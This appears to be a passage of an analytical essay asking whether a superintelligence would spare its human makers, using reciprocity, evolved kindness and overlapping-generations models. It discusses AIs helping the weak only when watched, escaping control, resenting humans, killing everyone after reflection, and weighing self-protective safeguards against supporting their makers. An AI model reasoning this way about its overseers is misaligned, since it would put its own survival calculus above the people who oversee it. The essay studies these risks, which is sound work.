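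These explanations are not very reassuring about a superintelligence, which could easily work out when kindness would benefit it and would seldom be wrong about who was watching. Caleiro also cites experiments in which people became less generous when they had longer to decide, which would suggest that reflection makes people less kind, but that evidence is weak. When 21 laboratories repeated the best-known experiment of this kind in 2017, time pressure made almost no difference on average.

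What an AI inherits depends on its training. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of loyalty, gratitude and revenge, and developers then reward the answers they approve of. This can teach a model to behave as a grateful person would without making it value anyone's welfare. Bin Tareaf's altered games suggest that a habit learned from people can persist when it is no longer advantageous. They also suggest that a trivial change to the prompt can disrupt the habit, which would make it poor protection for the weaker agent.

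Later training can also change a model's character in ways nobody intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to slip security flaws into code. When asked selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave hostile or harmful answers about a fifth of the time. If each generation of AI trains the next, concern for humans has to survive every round of training. If each round had a 5% chance of removing that concern, and it could never be regained, it would have a 60% chance of surviving ten rounds and an 8% chance of surviving fifty.

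### Would learned reciprocity cover those who cannot repay?

Developers might try to teach AIs to cooperate by having them play repeated games with each other. If every partner in these games can return a favour, an AI that helps everyone behaves exactly like one that helps only those who can reciprocate. Both earn the same reward, so training gives neither an advantage. The two AIs behave differently when they meet a partner who can never return a favour, which is the position humans would be in with a superintelligence.

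Developers could train the AI with some partners that are too weak ever to give anything back, and reward it for helping them. If one partner in ten were this weak, an AI that helped only those who could return the help would miss a tenth of its possible rewards, so training would discourage this policy. But the AI would still be getting something in return for its help, from the developers, so it may learn to help the weak only when somebody is evaluating it. To rule this out, developers would need to observe the AI while it was sure it was unobserved.

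Human kindness has gaps of this kind too. People evolved among partners who could often repay or hurt them. Many people now spend large sums on a sick dog but eat pigs, although neither animal can reward or punish them. So compassion can extend to the powerless, but only selectively, and the animals have little influence over which of them it covers.

An AI might inherit human anger along with human kindness. That anger could protect people, since AIs that resented betrayal might punish another AI for killing its makers even if they gained nothing by it. But they might also resent humans for deleting AIs or making them work without pay. An angry AI could be willing to harm humans even at a loss to itself, so the threat of a larger loss might not deter it. Although the strong have more reason to behave well when the weak are willing to punish them at a loss, the weak are in danger if the strong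 are willing to do the same.

### Would an AI keep its inherited motives?

A superintelligence could examine its motives and decide to change them. Caleiro recommends that people do something similar, and calls it "kicking the ladder". Empathy helped humans to cooperate, but people feel it more for those who are close or similar to them. The hormone oxytocin, for example, seems to make people kinder to their own group and harsher towards others. Caleiro therefore advises altruists to reason about consequences instead of following their feelings. The money someone gives to a beggar might have fed a family in a poorer country for a week.

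An AI that reasoned this way could be thoroughly altruistic and still abandon its makers if it decided that the resources people live on would do more good elsewhere. Caleiro accepts that even a friendly superintelligence might kill everyone if it concluded after long reflection that this was objectively better. In a milder scenario, it fills most of the universe with minds that feel as much pleasure as possible, but leaves each human a solar system out of gratitude for creating it. Eight billion people would then have 2 to 8% of the stars in the Milky Way, and a far smaller share of the universe.

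But gratitude towards one's makers favours particular people, as does the loyalty that leads a son to spend money on his own mother when strangers need it more. Caleiro urges altruists to set aside this kind of motive. Humans would be safer with an AI that cared about them in particular and did not regard this as a bias to correct.

### Fear of one's own successors

Even an AI with no concern for humans might worry that if it kills its makers, its own successors may do the same to it. Economists have studied a similar problem in families and pension schemes, where the young support old people who can never repay them.

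Suppose Rosa can give up *c* to provide her elderly father with a larger benefit *b*. He will not live long enough to return the help. But when Rosa is old, she will depend on her daughter Ines. The family's rule is that everyone must support their parent unless that parent broke the rule. If Rosa refuses, she saves *c* now, but Ines will later refuse to support her, and Rosa will lose *b*. Rosa therefore does at least as well by supporting her father if δ*b* ≥ *c*, where δ is again the discount factor.

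Ines does not need to be an altruistic punisher. She saves *c* by refusing to support Rosa, and her own child will still support her because the rule allows the refusal. Punishment therefore benefits the punisher, and the second-order free-rider problem disappears. Peter Hammond showed in 1975 that entirely selfish generations could keep up payments to the old under this kind of arrangement.

Jacques Crémer extended the idea to organisations in 1986. A law partner about to retire has little reason to work hard, but the younger partners will work hard if doing so earns them an equally comfortable final year. The prospect of retirement does not undo cooperation in earlier years, because some partners always still have something to lose. In 1992 Michihiro Kandori proved more generally that selfish players can sustain almost any arrangement that benefits them all, if they live long enough and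 their lives overlap for long enough.

Alessandro Cigno calls such rules *family constitutions*. In Cigno's version, middle-aged adults support both their children and their parents, but owe nothing to a parent who failed to do the same. Cigno also considered adults who can save for their own old age. If saving gives them a better return than the family does, they leave the arrangement, and it may collapse.

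Unlike Rosa, an AI might never grow weak. Let *q* be the chance that it will one day depend on a successor that it cannot control. It then has reason to support its makers if

δ*qb* ≥ *c*

This is the deterrence condition with *g* = *c*, *L* = δ*qb* and no punishment beyond the loss of support. Dividing by δ*b* gives *q* ≥ *c*/(δ*b*). With *c* = 1, *b* = 3 and δ = 0.9, *q* must be at least 1/2.7, or about 0.37.

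The size of *b* depends on what the AI wants. Suppose an AI that cares only about paperclips leaves its makers a millionth of its resources and expects its successor to leave it the same share. If the successor controls three times as much, the AI receives three times what it gave up, as in the example. But growth has to end eventually, and when a successor controls no more than its predecessor did, *b* equals *c* and the condition becomes δ*q* ≥ 1, which can't be met because δ is less than 1. An AI that valued its own survival could gain far more from being spared. If *b* were 1,000 times *c*, a *q* of about 0.001 would be enough.

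### Where the chain breaks

The arrangement depends on successors following the rule, and they might follow another one. If Rosa expects Ines to refuse to support her whatever happens, Rosa has no reason to support her father, so a family in which nobody supports the old is also stable. An AI that thinks its successor is only 60% likely to follow the rule needs a *q* of at least 0.62. The successor also has to know how the AI treated its makers, and whether the makers had done anything that excused the AI from supporting them. As with powerful outsiders, the successor might apply the rule only to AIs, which would leave humans unprotected.

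Someone also has to support the first generation, which may have done nothing to earn that support. Ida May Fuller, who received the first monthly payment from the American Social Security system in 1940, had paid in $24.75 and drew almost $23,000 before she died. The government made younger workers keep paying by taxing them. Nobody could tax the first superintelligence on behalf of humans, so it would have to start the arrangement voluntarily, in the hope that its successors would continue it.

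If the AIs knew which generation would be the last, the incentive would disappear. The last AI would have no successor to fear, so it would have no reason to give support. The AI before it would then have no reason to either, and so on back to the AI that humans made. An uncertain end does less damage because it only lowers *q*. If *q* would otherwise be 0.5, a 20% chance that no successor will ever exist reduces it to 0.4, which is still above the threshold of 0.37.

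An AI might also improve itself without being replaced. Unlike Rosa, who has to grow old, it can move to new hardware and add to its abilities. If it regards the improved version as itself, it has no successor to fear. Caleiro considers identity the hardest question about altruism in artificial agents, because it determines whether helping a later version is selfish or altruistic. An AI that expected an upgrade to change its goals might fear the new version as a parent might fear a hostile child. But it could delay the upgrade until it understood the effects, which would not help humans.

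The argument also fails if an AI can fully shape its successors, because it could then build them to support it regardless of how it had treated its own makers. Humans with that ability would not need the argument, since they could build an AI that cared about them. The argument therefore matters most if even a superintelligence would find it difficult to control a more capable successor. One reason to think it might is that an AI that had escaped its makers' control would know of at least one case where such control had failed. If it spread to other stars, it would also have to wait years for news of its distant copies, whose goals might drift in the meantime.

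Even then, safeguards might serve the AI better than setting a good example. Suppose *q* is 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same. If the AI does nothing, its expected loss is 0.5 × 2.7 = 1.35. If it supports its makers, it gives up 1 and loses nothing later, provided its successor follows the rule. If it could instead give up 0.5 for safeguards that reduced *q* to 0.1, its total expected loss would be only 0.5 + 0.1 × 2.7 = 0.77. Supporting its makers as well would then mean giving up another 1 to avoid an expected loss of just 0.27. Cigno found the same problem with savings: an agent that can secure its own future with a smaller sacrifice has no need to support its elders.
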